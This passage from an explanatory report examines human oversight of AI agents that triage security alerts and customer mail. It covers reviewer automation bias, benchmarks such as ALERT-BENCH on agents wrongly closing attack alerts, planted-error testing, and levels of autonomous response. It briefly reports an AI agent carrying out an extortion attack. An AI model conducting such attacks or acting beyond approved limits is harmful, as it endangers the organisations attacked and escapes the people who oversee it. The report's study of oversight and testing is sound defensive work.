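Bono's main result is that analysts with the agent found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as a control group without it. The comparison has the control group read every email and the other analysts read only those the agent flags, which is how the product normally works. The 6.5 figure also assumes that the agent makes no mistakes and that 12% of reported emails are malicious. If the agent's precision and recall are both 80%, close to what Microsoft finds in larger internal tests, the gain is 5.0 times. With the same precision and recall but 20% of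 emails malicious, it falls to 3.1 times. About four-fifths of the gain comes from leaving the cleared emails unread, and the rest from the agent's verdicts and explanations.

Bono works for Microsoft, which has an interest in a good result. The planted misses also came from only ten malicious emails, so a few unusually easy or difficult ones could have shifted the percentages. Still, Bono reports the 46% figure plainly, even though it makes human review of the product's decisions look weak.

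### Whether anyone should read the cleared emails

Bono concludes that analysts should not review emails the agent has cleared, because they would mostly agree with it. His percentages allow a rough comparison of the alternatives for the trial's queue of 25 emails, five malicious and 20 harmless. The times are approximate, and although Bono's table gives them in seconds, its totals make sense only if the figures for single emails are in minutes.

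| Arrangement | Malicious emails caught, of 5 | Harmless emails called malicious, of 20 | Analyst time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts without the agent | 4.1 | 7.1 | 57 minutes |
| Agent alone, with the planted errors | 4.0 | 1.0 | None |
| Analysts check only flagged emails | 3.5 | 0.5 | 13 minutes |
| Analysts see the verdicts and check everything | 4.1 | 3.2 | 50 minutes |

Reviewing the 20 cleared emails took about 37 minutes and caught the malicious email planted among them 54% of the time. That is 69 minutes for each extra malicious email caught, compared with less than four minutes in the flagged pile. The review also added nearly three false alarms. At £40 an hour, the 69 minutes cost £46. That is little to spend if a single phishing email could lead to a breach costing £500,000, but it is a lot of time for an analyst with 832 unopened alerts.

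The trial therefore supports a narrower conclusion than Bono's. Having analysts reread every cleared email while they can see the verdict is a poor use of their time, but if they never look at cleared emails, they catch fewer malicious ones. In the table, analysts who check everything catch 4.1 of the five malicious emails, and those who check only flagged emails catch 3.5. Bono notes that recall is not significantly lower, statistically, among analysts who check only flagged emails than in the control group, but groups of about 50 people are too small to rule out a real drop.

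A company could instead have analysts judge a random sample of cleared emails without showing them the verdict. Analysts in the control group caught 83% of the emails used for the planted misses. The sample would also show how often the agent is wrong, which nobody can learn from the flagged emails. Reviewers might do worse on real misses, though, because the agent had originally recognised the planted emails as malicious, and emails that the agent misses may be harder for people as well.

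Analysts removed about half of the agent's false alarms (second and third rows of the table), but they also rejected 12% of its correct "malicious" verdicts, which reduced the number of phishing emails caught from 4.0 to 3.5. Letting reviewers overrule the agent can therefore lower recall. A company that cares much more about missed attacks than about false alarms might require a second analyst to agree before anyone dismisses a flagged email.

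Most practitioners Thurner and colleagues interviewed wanted language models to lean towards false positives and leave the final check to people. Bono's results partly support this, since analysts kept their independence when the agent raised an alarm but lost it when the agent reassured them. But more false positives also mean more work and alert fatigue.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

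Reviewers also need evidence and the ability to use it. *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026) tested this with 12 full-time analysts at one SOC in German-speaking Europe. Each analyst had 30 minutes to give a verdict and a written reason for each of six cases from the SOC's past alerts, two real threats and four false alarms. They used the SOC's normal tools, without any AI.

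The analysts got 60 of the 72 verdicts right (83%), including 19 of the 24 on real threats and 41 of the 48 on false alarms. They gave 57 explanations with their correct verdicts, but only 22 of these (39%) identified the real cause. In one case, developers had set off an alert with traffic that a firewall rule specifically allowed. Eleven analysts correctly called it a false alarm, but only one could explain why. Another alert was for a blocked connection to a server that attackers use to control infected machines, and some analysts merely repeated the alert's name as their explanation.

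An analyst who reaches the right verdict for the wrong reason may still get the next case wrong. One who dismisses the developers' traffic because it "looks normal" would probably also dismiss an intruder whose traffic looks normal. Analysts who can't say why a case is harmless will also find it hard to dispute the software's opposite verdict when it comes with a confident explanation.

Many of the analysts complained of missing information, but nearly all of what they wanted was in the logs or the SOC's device inventory. The best performers compared several fields and looked up the machines involved. One analyst finished in 18 minutes and expressed high confidence without looking at the detailed fields. Neither experience nor confidence reliably predicted who would explain a case well, so a company can't assume that senior reviewers will be careful.

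This was a small study, and the researchers both chose the cases and judged the analysts' explanations. Some analysts may have understood a case but explained it badly. Most said they needed more time, and none could ask a colleague, as they might in normal work. The correct answer also wasn't always clear. The paper lists a Windows connectivity check as a false alarm, but a footnote calls it a true alarm because that machine should never have made such a request.

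Clearer instructions about which evidence to collect may help analysts recognise alerts that need escalation. In the experiment by Kersten and colleagues, ten junior analysts each assessed 80 alerts, including some from attacks that the researchers had replayed on the network. Five analysts followed a set process in which they checked whether the alert was relevant, looked for related alerts, examined the machine's behaviour and then searched for signs that an attack had succeeded. They missed 11% of the alerts that deserved escalation, while the five who worked in their own way missed 34%. Both groups did equally well on harmless alerts, so the process did not simply make analysts more suspicious. However, the researchers did not assign the analysts at random, and the senior analyst who set the correct answers had helped to design the process.

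AI summaries can hide evidence from reviewers, because a reviewer who sees only the summary can't notice what it omits. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) cites a study of 18 analysts and 50 real incidents in which summaries written by a language model alone often left out critical details or contained errors. Summaries that analysts wrote together with the model took less effort and were easier to read.

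### What this means for customer mail

Little comparable research seems to exist on customer-service staff who check an AI system's sorting or draft replies. Approval records are a poor substitute because a system like ByteDance's can count an analyst's silence as approval. The second part of the court study is the closest good evidence, because checking whether a debt claim has the right papers resembles checking a complaint or an invoice against company records.

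Worledge and colleagues built an assistant that indicates whether a case meets each legal requirement and quotes the passage it relied on. They gave 66 law students 80 minutes of training and asked each to review 12 cases, with or without the assistant. Students who had it got about 94% of the requirements right, compared with 88% for the others, and were 26% faster. They caught most of its wrong recommendations but followed some. On most requirements, they were slightly more accurate than the assistant alone.

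The students were new to the work and had up to ten minutes per case, so court staff with four minutes might do worse. There were also few faulty cases. With the assistant, students found 94% of the 18 claims that asked for too much money, up from 61%. But they found only 63% of the 19 address errors, down from 68%, a difference of one case.

These reviewers caught most of the software's mistakes, while nearly half of Bono's analysts missed the planted one. A likely reason is that a quotation is quick to check. If the assistant gives the date of the last payment and highlights it in the document, a student can confirm it in seconds. A "not malicious" verdict means that something is absent, so an analyst can confirm it only by searching the whole email again.

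Human review of customer mail should work better for extracted facts and draft replies than for messages the software has marked as routine. If the software records that a customer wants a £1,240 refund for order 58213 and highlights the sentence, an employee can verify it almost at once. But if it labels a message "nothing urgent", the employee has to read the whole message to find an urgent remark about relief valves.

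### Explanations and deciding first

Software companies often suggest explanations as a remedy for automation bias. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's recommendation, whether it was right or wrong. Teams did no better with explanations than with only the answer and a confidence score. *Trusting the Tool* adds that explanations can reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone, a condition that fits the court study.

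The form of the explanation also matters. In *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2025), 12 security analysts and 12 students sorted simulated alerts with four kinds of explanation. They were right 65% of the time with a confidence display and 71% with a short written reason. This rose to 78% when the software described what would have changed its verdict, for example that it would have ranked the alert lower if the sender's address had not been on a list of known threats, and to 82% with a confidence display that users could expand to read the reasoning. Written reasons were the fastest to use, but novices trusted them too much. Rajhans works for the security vendor Palo Alto Networks. The study had no group without explanations, so it can't show whether any of the four was better than none.

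Another remedy is to have reviewers record their own verdict before they see the software's. Researchers call this a cognitive forcing function, and *Trusting the Tool* reports that it reduces over-reliance. If an analyst marks an email as malicious and then learns that the agent cleared it, both have a reason to check it again. The company also gets a record of how often reviewers change a correct verdict to a wrong one after seeing the software's.

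The drawback is that the reviewer has to do all the work first, which again takes 167 hours for 1,000 alerts a day. Deciding first is more practical for a few serious cases, such as making a large payment or shutting down a server, and for random samples of what the software has closed.

### The power to change the outcome

A reviewer may spot an error but be unable to act on it, as in the Target case, where nobody acted on the SOC's alarm. A service-desk employee may see that a customer deserves a refund but lack permission to give one, or may read the automatic reply only after it has gone out. An approval step can also discourage corrections if employees have to give written reasons for rejecting the software's decision but not for accepting it.

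*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) lists four conditions for effective oversight. Overseers need causal power, meaning that they can change what happens, and epistemic access, meaning that they can understand the situation well enough to judge it. They also need enough self-control to act on their judgement, and suitable intentions. A tired analyst may lack the self-control, and an employee whose bonus depends on closing tickets quickly may not have the right intentions. A company can check each of these conditions before it describes a process as supervised.

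### Green's critique

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021) that policymakers have relied on human oversight without good evidence that it works. Green examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents. Of these, 20 restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 stressed that people must keep their discretion, and seven required human involvement to be "meaningful". The paper is about government use of algorithms, not what the law requires of companies.

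Green's first objection is that people can't do what these policies ask. An organisation could satisfy a ban on "solely" automated decisions by having someone approve them without thought. Even people with real discretion often follow bad advice and overrule good advice. Police in London believed that matches from a face-recognition system were right three times as often as they were. In several parts of the United States, judges overrode recommendations to release defendants so often that detention rates rose. Green also finds it contradictory that organisations adopt software because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to detect its mistakes.

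His second objection is that oversight makes poor systems easier to accept. Having a reviewer reassures the public and gives managers and vendors someone to blame. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false face-recognition match, the police chief and the companies behind the system blamed the investigators. Green points out that the chief and the vendors had chosen to use a system known to be unreliable.

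Green would make institutions justify a system before they use it. An agency should first show that the decision is suitable for software and that the software is reliable. If it plans to rely on human reviewers, it should test whether they improve the results, first with ordinary people and then with its own staff. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan.

One reply is that Green generalises too far from decisions that are unusually hard to check. An employee can look up whether an order exists, but a judge has no such way to check whether a defendant will commit another crime. The law students who reviewed debt cases did better with AI than without it, and Green himself cites an evaluation in which child-welfare staff in Pennsylvania overrode many of an algorithm's errors. He accepts that better design might improve oversight and mentions having people decide first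 as a promising method. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* similarly argues that regulators should say what makes oversight effective before they require it.

These replies weaken Green's first objection more than his second, because even a competent reviewer can make people less willing to ask whether a company should use the system at all. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) adds that this debate focuses on the system's operator, and asks whether the person affected can understand and question the decision. For example, if the software files a customer's complaint as routine and the supervisor never sees it, having a supervisor does little to help that customer.

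Green wrote about governments, where a wrong decision can deprive someone of their liberty. A company sorting orders for pump seals doesn't need a public vote, but it can adopt his demand for evidence with little effort. It could plant 100 known errors among the cases its staff review over several months, as Bono did in his trial, and count how many they correct. If they corrected 54, the company could be fairly confident that the true rate was between 44% and 64%. It should remove the planted cases before they reach a customer or delay a response to a real attack, and it should tell staff that such tests take place. Knowing about the tests may make staff more careful than usual, in which case the measured rate will be somewhat higher than their normal one.

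## Cases an AI agent investigates and closes

Some companies now let an AI agent investigate each alert and close the ones it classifies as harmless. Reviewers may never see those alerts, so they may have no chance to correct the agent's mistakes. Microsoft sells such an agent for its security software. If the agent classifies an alert as a false alarm, it records that verdict and resolves the alert. If it classifies the alert as malicious, the incident stays open for an analyst. Bono tested this same agent on reported emails, and Microsoft is now extending it to some alerts about cloud servers and user accounts.

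### How an agent investigates an alert

*Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov, 2026) describes a simple system whose steps are easy to follow. The test alert concerns a web server and reads only "Suspicious behaviour".

1. A fixed query summarises the server's network log for the half-hour around the alert. It counts the alerts and lists the rules that fired most often and the busiest addresses.
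2. A language model reads the alert and the summary, then plans a search. It picks up to four ready-made queries, may write one of its own, and chooses keywords to look for in the login and system logs.
3. Ordinary software checks the queries, blocks any that would change data, and runs the rest.
4. A second call to the model summarises the results. In one run, these included 286 failed logins for a single user from a single address.
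5. A third call gives a verdict of malicious, benign or uncertain, or asks for one more round of searching.

The researchers ran each of four small models 100 times on logs from an attack and 100 times on logs from a quiet period. With the searches, no model called more than 4% of the attack runs benign, but without them, one model called them all benign. GPT-5-mini recognised the attack every time but called every harmless run uncertain, so an analyst would still have had to look at all of them. Every attack run used the same attack, so the test is better evidence of the models' consistency than of the range of attacks they can recognise.

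### Why a wrong closure is worse

An analyst who receives an approved network scan that the agent escalated by mistake spends ten minutes on it, sees the mistake and can correct it. But if the agent closes the alert about the accounts clerk's stolen password, the intruder carries on, and the company's records list the alert as investigated and harmless. The SOC's statistics may improve, because fewer alerts are waiting.

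Wrongly closing an alert can also reveal a more serious weakness in the agent than wrongly escalating one. *SIR-Bench*, from Amazon Web Services, argues that an agent usually escalates a harmless alert out of caution over ambiguous evidence, but that an agent that closes an alert about a real attack has more likely investigated superficially or invented a fact.

How an agent treats uncertain cases therefore matters a great deal. *CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of cooperating agents that escalates an alert if any of its lines of investigation warrants it. But the system also has a category for alerts with insufficient evidence, which it counts as needing no action. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026) instead proposes always escalating when uncertainty is high. That is safer, though it could leave analysts with most of the queue if the agent is as hesitant as GPT-5-mini.

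Some closures don't involve an agent. Elastic, which sells SIEM software, describes a workflow that closes certain alerts as soon as one query finds a match, for instance when the same internet address has made a successful low-risk login in the past 24 hours. The workflow doesn't create a case, so analysts have nothing to review. This takes little effort and is probably right most of the time, but an intruder working through the clerk's own laptop would have the same address as the clerk.

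### ALERT-BENCH

The most detailed evidence on wrong closures comes from ALERT-BENCH, a test that Tsegai and colleagues published in October 2026. They replayed four days of recorded activity from a test network into a working SIEM, which raised alerts on both an attack and ordinary use. The agent received one alert at a time and had to search the SIEM for evidence before closing or escalating it. Of the 1,247 alerts in the sample, 225 came from the attack.

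The researchers compared five common ways of organising an agent's reasoning, using the same model, GPT-4.1, and the same search tools for each. Some of the counts in the table were calculated from the published rates.

| Method | How the agent reaches a verdict | Attack alerts closed, of 225 | Harmless alerts escalated, of 1,022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | Makes up to three searches, then decides | 91 (40.4%) | 1 |
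| Self-Refine | Investigates, then criticises and revises its own verdict | 115 (51.1%) | 65 |
| ReAct | Chooses each search after seeing the last result | 116 (51.6%) | 15 |
| Self-Consistency | Runs three ReAct investigations and takes a majority vote | 122 (54.2%) | 3 |
| Chain-of-Verification | Writes and answers checking questions, then revises its verdict | 158 (70.2%) | 69 |

The simplest method missed the fewest attack alerts, and the one that missed the most used over six times as much text per alert.

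Many of the misses followed searches that found nothing. ReAct closed 98.6% of attack alerts when none of its searches returned a record, compared with 30.3% when at least one did. An empty result shows only that the particular search found nothing. For example, a search for the clerk's name in a firewall log that records only internet addresses will find nothing, whatever she has done. But because most alerts in the queue are harmless, closing them after empty searches looks reasonable. Across the five methods, 937 such closures were right and 211 were wrong.

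Asking the agent to check its own work made its verdicts less accurate. With Self-Refine, it changed 95 verdicts, correcting 16 mistakes and making 79 correct verdicts wrong. With Chain-of-Verification, it corrected 25 mistakes and made 132 correct verdicts wrong. In 74 of the 95 Self-Refine changes, the agent had retrieved no new records, so it was mostly reinterpreting what it had already read.

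The agents also did not investigate more thoroughly before closing an alert than before escalating one, even though nobody would look at a closed alert again. In four of the five methods, they found fewer useful search results before closing an alert.

The five methods often missed different attack alerts. If a company escalated every alert that at least one of them would escalate, it would miss only 26 of the 225 attack alerts (11.6%) and send 27% of all alerts to analysts. *SENTINEL-RL* includes a smaller version of this safeguard, in which an alarm from either the agent or a separate statistical system forces an investigation.

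### A separate challenger and judge

Tsegai and colleagues then designed AIDA, a system that divides the work among three language model roles. A "strategist" plans the searches and proposes a verdict, citing its evidence. An "adversary" sees the evidence and the proposed verdict, but not the strategist's reasoning, and looks for contradictions and gaps. A "judge" makes the final decision or asks for another round of searching. The judge may close an alert only if there is positive evidence of a harmless explanation or the investigation is complete enough to justify closing it.

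In one case, a user logged in to a mail server seven times in three minutes, and the strategist took this for an attack. The adversary pointed out that no logins had failed and that the address was inside the network, as one would expect when a mail program reconnects. The judge correctly closed the alert.

AIDA missed 7 of the 225 attack alerts (3.1%) and escalated 12 harmless ones. It sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, but 18% of the test alerts were real, a far higher share than most SOCs see. At the example company, where about ten of the day's 1,000 alerts are real, the same error rates would mean about 21 escalations a day, which one analyst could handle in half a shift. AIDA cost about $0.11 per alert, which would be about $110 a day for the company.

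It is less clear that the adversary and judge caused the drop in misses. The judge overruled the strategist 31 times in the main test, each time closing a harmless alert that the strategist would have escalated, so it prevented false alarms rather than misses. In a smaller test on 300 alerts, the strategist alone missed 4 of 54 attack alerts, the same number as the full system, while using less than a fifth as much text. It escalated five harmless alerts, compared with one for the full system.

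The strategist's instructions may explain much of the improvement. They say that closing an alert is the higher-stakes decision, that an empty search does not show an alert is harmless, and that the alert's own text may be the only evidence of a scan. Tsegai and colleagues did not test these instructions separately. They also refined AIDA's instructions on 170 other alerts from the same recording, which may have helped it in the main test. A company that already runs an agent could try similar instructions before paying for three roles.

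The test has other limits. Two detection rules produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts, all from someone scanning a website for weaknesses. All the alerts belonged to a single attack, so the 40.4% is a share of alerts, not of intrusions, and an analyst who followed up any of the 134 alerts that Direct-Prompt escalated might have uncovered the rest. But only five alerts came from other stages of the attack, and AIDA missed four of them, including one of the two raised when the attacker gained administrator rights. Five alerts are too few to estimate a rate, but missing an attacker with administrator rights is much worse than missing another website scan.

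On a second recording with more varied attacks, AIDA missed only 1 of 20 attack alerts and escalated only 2 of 317 harmless ones. In the missed case, the strategist searched for a web address that appeared only once in the logs and found nothing but the original alert. The adversary and judge accepted this, so a separate reviewer is of little help when it relies on the same incomplete search. The choice of model also matters. Qwen3.5 9B, a small open model, matched GPT-4.1 on the 300 alerts, while Llama 3.1 8B missed 91% of the attack alerts.

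### Why other tests give different results

Other evaluations have found agents that miss far fewer attacks but raise many more false alarms. In *SIR-Bench*, Amazon's agent missed 14 of 475 attacks (2.9%) and escalated 85 of 319 harmless cases (27%). Amazon estimates that its experienced analysts miss 10–15% of attacks and escalate 20–30% of harmless cases, though this estimate comes from their daily work, not the same test. The agent found only 42% of the further evidence that engineers thought a good investigation should uncover. It often reached the right verdict without establishing everything the attacker had done.

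*Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested five models by giving them the relevant logs in chunks, so the models did not have to search for them. In one set of logs, two Gemini models caught all five attacks but flagged 18 of 21 harmless chunks. GPT-5 mini flagged no harmless chunks but missed three of the five attacks. In another set, every model caught all five attacks, and the share of harmless chunks flagged ranged from 8% to 80% across the models.

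The need to search probably explains part of the difference from ALERT-BENCH. Models given suspicious-looking logs tend to report too many attacks, but an agent that searches badly may not find any suspicious logs. The scoring also differed, since a model in the test by Anand and colleagues got credit for catching an attack if it flagged any chunk of the logs.

Newer models seem to search more persistently. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 25 investigations, each with several questions. GPT-4o gave up on 26% of the questions, while the newer Claude 4.5 Sonnet gave up on fewer than 2%. Even so, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the best of the 11, answered every question correctly in only 8 of the 25 investigations, often because one early mistake led to others. The agent that missed 40.4% in ALERT-BENCH used GPT-4.1, which dates from April 2025.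 An agent using a current model might well miss fewer, but a company would have to test its own agent to find out.

### What working SOCs report

Figures from live use rarely answer this question. Elastic reports that the verdicts of the AI agents in its own security operations centre now match the analysts' reasons for closing cases 92% of the time, up from 60%. The company kept the same model but gave the agents more context, such as instructions for each detection rule, details of the employee concerned, and the analysts' reasons for closing similar cases in the past 30 days.

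This is a useful improvement, since analysts had stopped reading the earlier summaries. But the 92% does not measure how many attacks the agents called harmless. Elastic gives the example of a rule that has fired 50 times, 48 of them false positives. A program that always answered "false positive" would be right 96% of the time on that rule and miss both real threats. Analysts can also now accept the AI verdict with one click, which fills in the closing notes and closes the case, so some of the agreement may be due to automation bias.

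Elastic instructs one of the agents to treat the analysts' past decisions as the truth. If an analyst wrongly closes a case, that mistake becomes evidence for closing the next one. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* finds that the field still lacks a formal, auditable way to learn from closed cases without gradually suppressing real alerts or letting attackers create blind spots.

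*ADR* (2026), which describes a system for detecting attacks on companies' AI agents, reports that 34% of the alerts the system sent to analysts were real threats and 49% were false positives. The other 17% were correct alerts about harmless activity, mostly the company's own attack tests. These figures cover only the alerts that people saw, so they don't measure how many attacks the system missed.

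### Customers who get no answer

Similar errors happen with mail. Suppose the customer with the wrong pump seals writes, "Could you tell me why I have now received the wrong size twice?" An agent might file this as a query rather than a complaint, send a size chart and close the case. The complaint would then go unrecorded, and the company could miss a legal deadline for answering it. If the customer writes again, the agent may treat the new message as another query unless it looks for the customer's earlier cases.

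An agent can also mistake a real customer's message for spam when a search finds nothing. A factory buyer whose work email is down might write from a private address to ask for an urgent part. The agent searches the customer records for that address, finds nothing and marks the message as spam. Before deciding, it should also search for the order number and the factory's name, and it should mark the message as spam only if it has positive evidence, such as a link to a known scam. If it is still unsure, it should pass the message to an employee.

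Unlike the victims of a missed intrusion, customers usually know when something has gone wrong. The company can count how many people write or phone again within two weeks of a closed case and read those cases first. This won't reveal the new customer who got no answer and bought the part elsewhere.

### How many closed messages to check

To find those cases, the company has to read a random sample of closed messages. Suppose employees read 1,000 and find no mistakes. If the true error rate is p, the chance of drawing n messages without a single error is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still plausible, at the usual 95% confidence level, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

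(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

If employees check a sample of 1,000 messages and find no errors, the statistical rule of three puts the upper limit on the error rate at 3/1,000, or 0.3%, with 95% confidence. The company's classifier passes about 9,700 messages a day as routine, so up to about 29 messages could still be wrongly closed every day. If employees find one error in the sample, the limit rises to about 0.47%, or 46 messages a day.

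Reading a sample of 1,000 messages at one minute each takes nearly 17 hours. Showing that the error rate is below 0.1% would require reading 3,000 messages without finding an error, which would take 50 hours.

The calculation assumes that the employees notice every error. If they notice only 80% of errors, the limit after a sample of 1,000 in which they find none is 0.375%, or about 36 messages a day. Missed errors are another reason to hide the software's verdict from the employees.

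The company can find more errors for the same effort by also checking the riskiest closures. In ALERT-BENCH, 18% of closures were wrong when all the agent's searches had returned nothing, compared with 9% of the others. For mail, the riskiest group might be messages marked as spam that mention an order number. The company should keep the results of these checks separate from the random sample, because including them would make the overall error rate look too high.

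A very small test can prove little. Lazer and colleagues report that a triage agent made no mistakes on six alerts, four of which seem to have been attacks. By the same formula, an agent that misses half of all attacks would still catch all four about 6% of the time.

### Planting test attacks

Random samples are much less useful for security alerts. Suppose the company's agent closes 980 alerts a day, or about 358,000 a year, and one of them was the only sign of an intrusion. A random sample of 1,000 would have a 0.3% chance of including that alert. An analyst would need 167 hours to read the sample and would still have to recognise the attack. Sampling can show that the agent closes many alerts carelessly, but it will almost never find a single missed intrusion.

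Security teams therefore need to stage their own attacks and see how the agent responds. Anand and colleagues created many of their test cases with Atomic Red Team, a collection of scripted attack techniques. *SIR-Bench* replayed past incidents in separate cloud accounts, changing details such as names, locations and timing. Security engineers reviewed each variation and rejected about 15% as unrealistic or lacking enough evidence to investigate.

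If the agent escalates all 100 planted attacks, the rule of three puts its miss rate below about 3% for attacks of that kind. The attacks have to differ from each other, because 100 copies of one attack mostly show how the agent handles that attack. Some should leave only a single trace, since agents are likely to close those cases when a search finds nothing. The test should also start on the network, not with a ready-made alert, so that the company can see whether the detector, the agent or the analyst missed the attack. The agent must not be able to recognise the test from clues such as a computer named "test-server".

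The company should repeat the tests whenever the model or its instructions change. *SENTINEL-RL* requires every new version of its model to reach a minimum recall before it is used. Planted attacks still cover only techniques the testers know, and Canale's detection system did much worse on attack types added after he had tuned it. So whenever the company discovers an intrusion by another route, it should search the closed alerts for traces of it.

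Analysts may close a planted attack as harmless because they know that colleagues staged it. If the agent learns from past closures, as Elastic's agents do, it may then close a real attack that uses the same technique. The company should record planted attacks as attacks in the agent's history or leave them out.

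## Acting without prior approval

Closing an alert changes nothing on the network, but an AI agent can often also disconnect an employee's laptop, lock their account or shut down a server. Security companies call this autonomous response when the software does it without asking anyone first. Correspondence software has comparable powers when it can send a reply, issue a refund or pay an invoice.

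### Four levels of autonomy

Suppose a detector flags the 400 MB upload from the clerk's laptop at 3.10 a.m., when nobody is on duty. What happens next depends on how much the company lets the software do without approval.

| Arrangement | What the software does | If nobody responds |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends | Suggests a block, which an analyst has to carry out | The upload continues |
| Acts after confirmation | Prepares the block and carries it out once someone approves | The upload continues |
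| Acts unless vetoed | Announces the block and carries it out after, say, five minutes | The upload stops at 3.15 |
| Acts and reports | Blocks the upload and tells staff afterwards | The upload stops at 3.10 |

Microsoft's Copilot for Security suggests to analysts how to contain an incident. Darktrace's product can either wait for an operator to approve each action or act by itself and report. Darktrace says that many customers start by requiring approval and switch to fully autonomous mode within weeks. Customers can also restrict autonomous action to certain times, devices or events, so a company could require approval by day and let the software act alone at night. Blackpoint Cyber's agent acts and reports. According to SecurityInfoWatch's *Blackpoint Cyber Launches AI SOC Agent for Autonomous Identity Threat Response* (2026), it contains threats to Microsoft 365 and Google accounts by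 itself if its confidence is high.

Staff can veto an automated action only if the system waits for a set time before taking it. Splunk's *Why Assume AI Breach is the Next Evolution in Security* describes something close to a veto. The company authorises scripted responses in advance, and staff supervise them and override them when necessary. But if a script finishes in two seconds, staff can only reverse what it did.

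Splunk calls this "on the loop", as opposed to "in the loop", where a person approves each action. Not everyone uses these terms the same way. In August 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice that distinguishes humans in, on and out of the loop. Heaton's (2026) summary, *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own*, seems to put approval of each step under "on the loop". A company buying such a product would do better to ask what happens if nobody responds than to rely on these terms.

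### Darktrace's graded actions

Autonomous software can take steps between doing nothing and shutting everything down. Darktrace lists several actions, which would affect the clerk's laptop as follows.

1. Blocking matching connections stops the upload and any later connection of the same kind. The clerk can still use everything else.
2. Enforcing the "pattern of life" allows only what the software considers normal for this laptop, or for similar laptops.
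3. Blocking all outgoing or all incoming traffic stops the laptop from sending or receiving anything.
4. Quarantine cuts the laptop off entirely.

The software can choose among these itself. It can also instruct other products, such as a firewall or the endpoint security on the laptop.

A narrow block does less damage if the alert is false, but it is easier to evade. An intruder who can't reach one file-sharing site may be able to use another type of connection. Enforcing the pattern of life would probably stop that too, but it would also stop the clerk from doing anything new, and the intruder could still read the invoices she reads every day.

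*Why AAA Washington Chose Autonomous Response* (Nichols, 2022) describes how one customer introduced the product. AAA Washington, an American motoring organisation, had nobody to respond to an attack at 3 a.m. It still began in human-confirmation mode because it was averse to risk, which would have left that gap open unless someone confirmed actions at night. Nichols, a security analyst there, found the proposed actions accurate and says the software never tried to quarantine a device. His account appeared on Darktrace's own website and gives no count of mistakes.

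In its first week, the software also reported that a backup machine was sending 1 GB to a distant data centre every other night, which staff hadn't known. Nichols doesn't say whether the transfers were legitimate. If they were, blocking them without approval could have stopped the company's backups, and staff might not have noticed until they needed a backup.

### The speed argument

Most vendors justify autonomous response by the speed of attacks. Their argument has three premises:

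1. Attackers can do serious damage before a person approves a response.
2. That delay costs more than blocking something harmless.
3. If the software blocks something harmless, staff can undo it.

Curt Aubley, chief executive of the security company Sevii, argues in *Autonomous AI Defense* (2026) that software should block first and let people review the decision afterwards. An executive of Holocron Security argues in BizTechReports' *Machine-Speed Cyber Warfare Forces Shift Beyond Human-in-the-Loop Security Models* (2026) that faster triage isn't enough, because a person still has to approve the action. Both companies sell what they recommend. Their customers seem willing, at least according to a sponsored article in Cybersecurity Dive, *AI-assisted detection is easy to trust. AI-led containment isn't* (2026), which reports that 91% of security practitioners plan to give AI more autonomy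 in 2027.

### Can people approve a block in time?

The usual measure of attack speed is breakout time, the time an intruder takes to get from a first foothold to another machine or greater access. The security vendor CrowdStrike (2026) reports that breakout time averaged 29 minutes in criminal intrusions in 2025. The fastest breakout took 27 seconds, and in one intrusion the attacker began copying data out within four minutes.

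At the spare-parts company, an analyst who opened the right alert immediately and spent ten minutes on it would have 19 minutes left to get approval and act. That is possible, but the alert is more likely to be waiting behind hundreds of others. In the 27-second attack, no one could approve a response in time to stop it.

Some criminals break into a network and then hand their access to a second group. Mandiant found that the median time to this hand-off fell from over eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. But the first group now often installs the second group's malware during the break-in, so the figure doesn't mean that anyone encrypts a network in 22 seconds. Hand-offs occurred in only 9% of Mandiant's 2025 investigations, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Espionage is much slower. Mandiant's median time to discover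 it was 122 days, so half an hour spent on approval would rarely matter.

Marcus Hutchins, the researcher who stopped the WannaCry worm in 2017, accepts that attacks are getting faster but rejects much of the sales pitch. MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026) points out that breakout times were falling before ChatGPT existed, and that the SQL Slammer worm doubled its infections every 8.5 seconds in 2003. Hutchins also argues that the SOC often isn't the cause of the delay, because other departments may debate the response for days after it declares an incident. If containment takes 30 minutes, an average attacker can move faster than the defenders even when software triages the alert instantly.

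This suggests that a company could let the analyst on duty disconnect a laptop without consulting anyone, which is less drastic than using autonomous software. That would remove the debate and leave the decision to a person, but it wouldn't help a company with nobody on duty.

Hutchins also wrote in September 2026 that AI-automated attacks were still extremely rare, but this may already be out of date. In February, the chief scientist of the security firm NCC Group said in its *International AI Safety Report* (2026) that he saw little evidence of AI carrying out attacks. In July, the security company Sysdig described an extortion attack by an AI agent. The agent took 31 seconds to work out why a login had failed, according to The Next Web's *An AI agent just ran a full ransomware attack* (2026). IT Pro's *It's a marker of where extortion tradecraft is heading* notes that the operation still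 needed a human in the loop. By December, the American cybersecurity agency CISA was asking for faster containment as agencies faced more pervasive AI-assisted attacks, according to Eddy's *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* (2026). The NCSC published its own warning that month, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

The first premise therefore holds for fast criminal attacks, whether or not the attackers use AI, but it is much weaker for slow intrusions. A company can also sometimes deal with the delay in approving a block by changing who may approve it.

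### Does waiting cost more than a wrong block?

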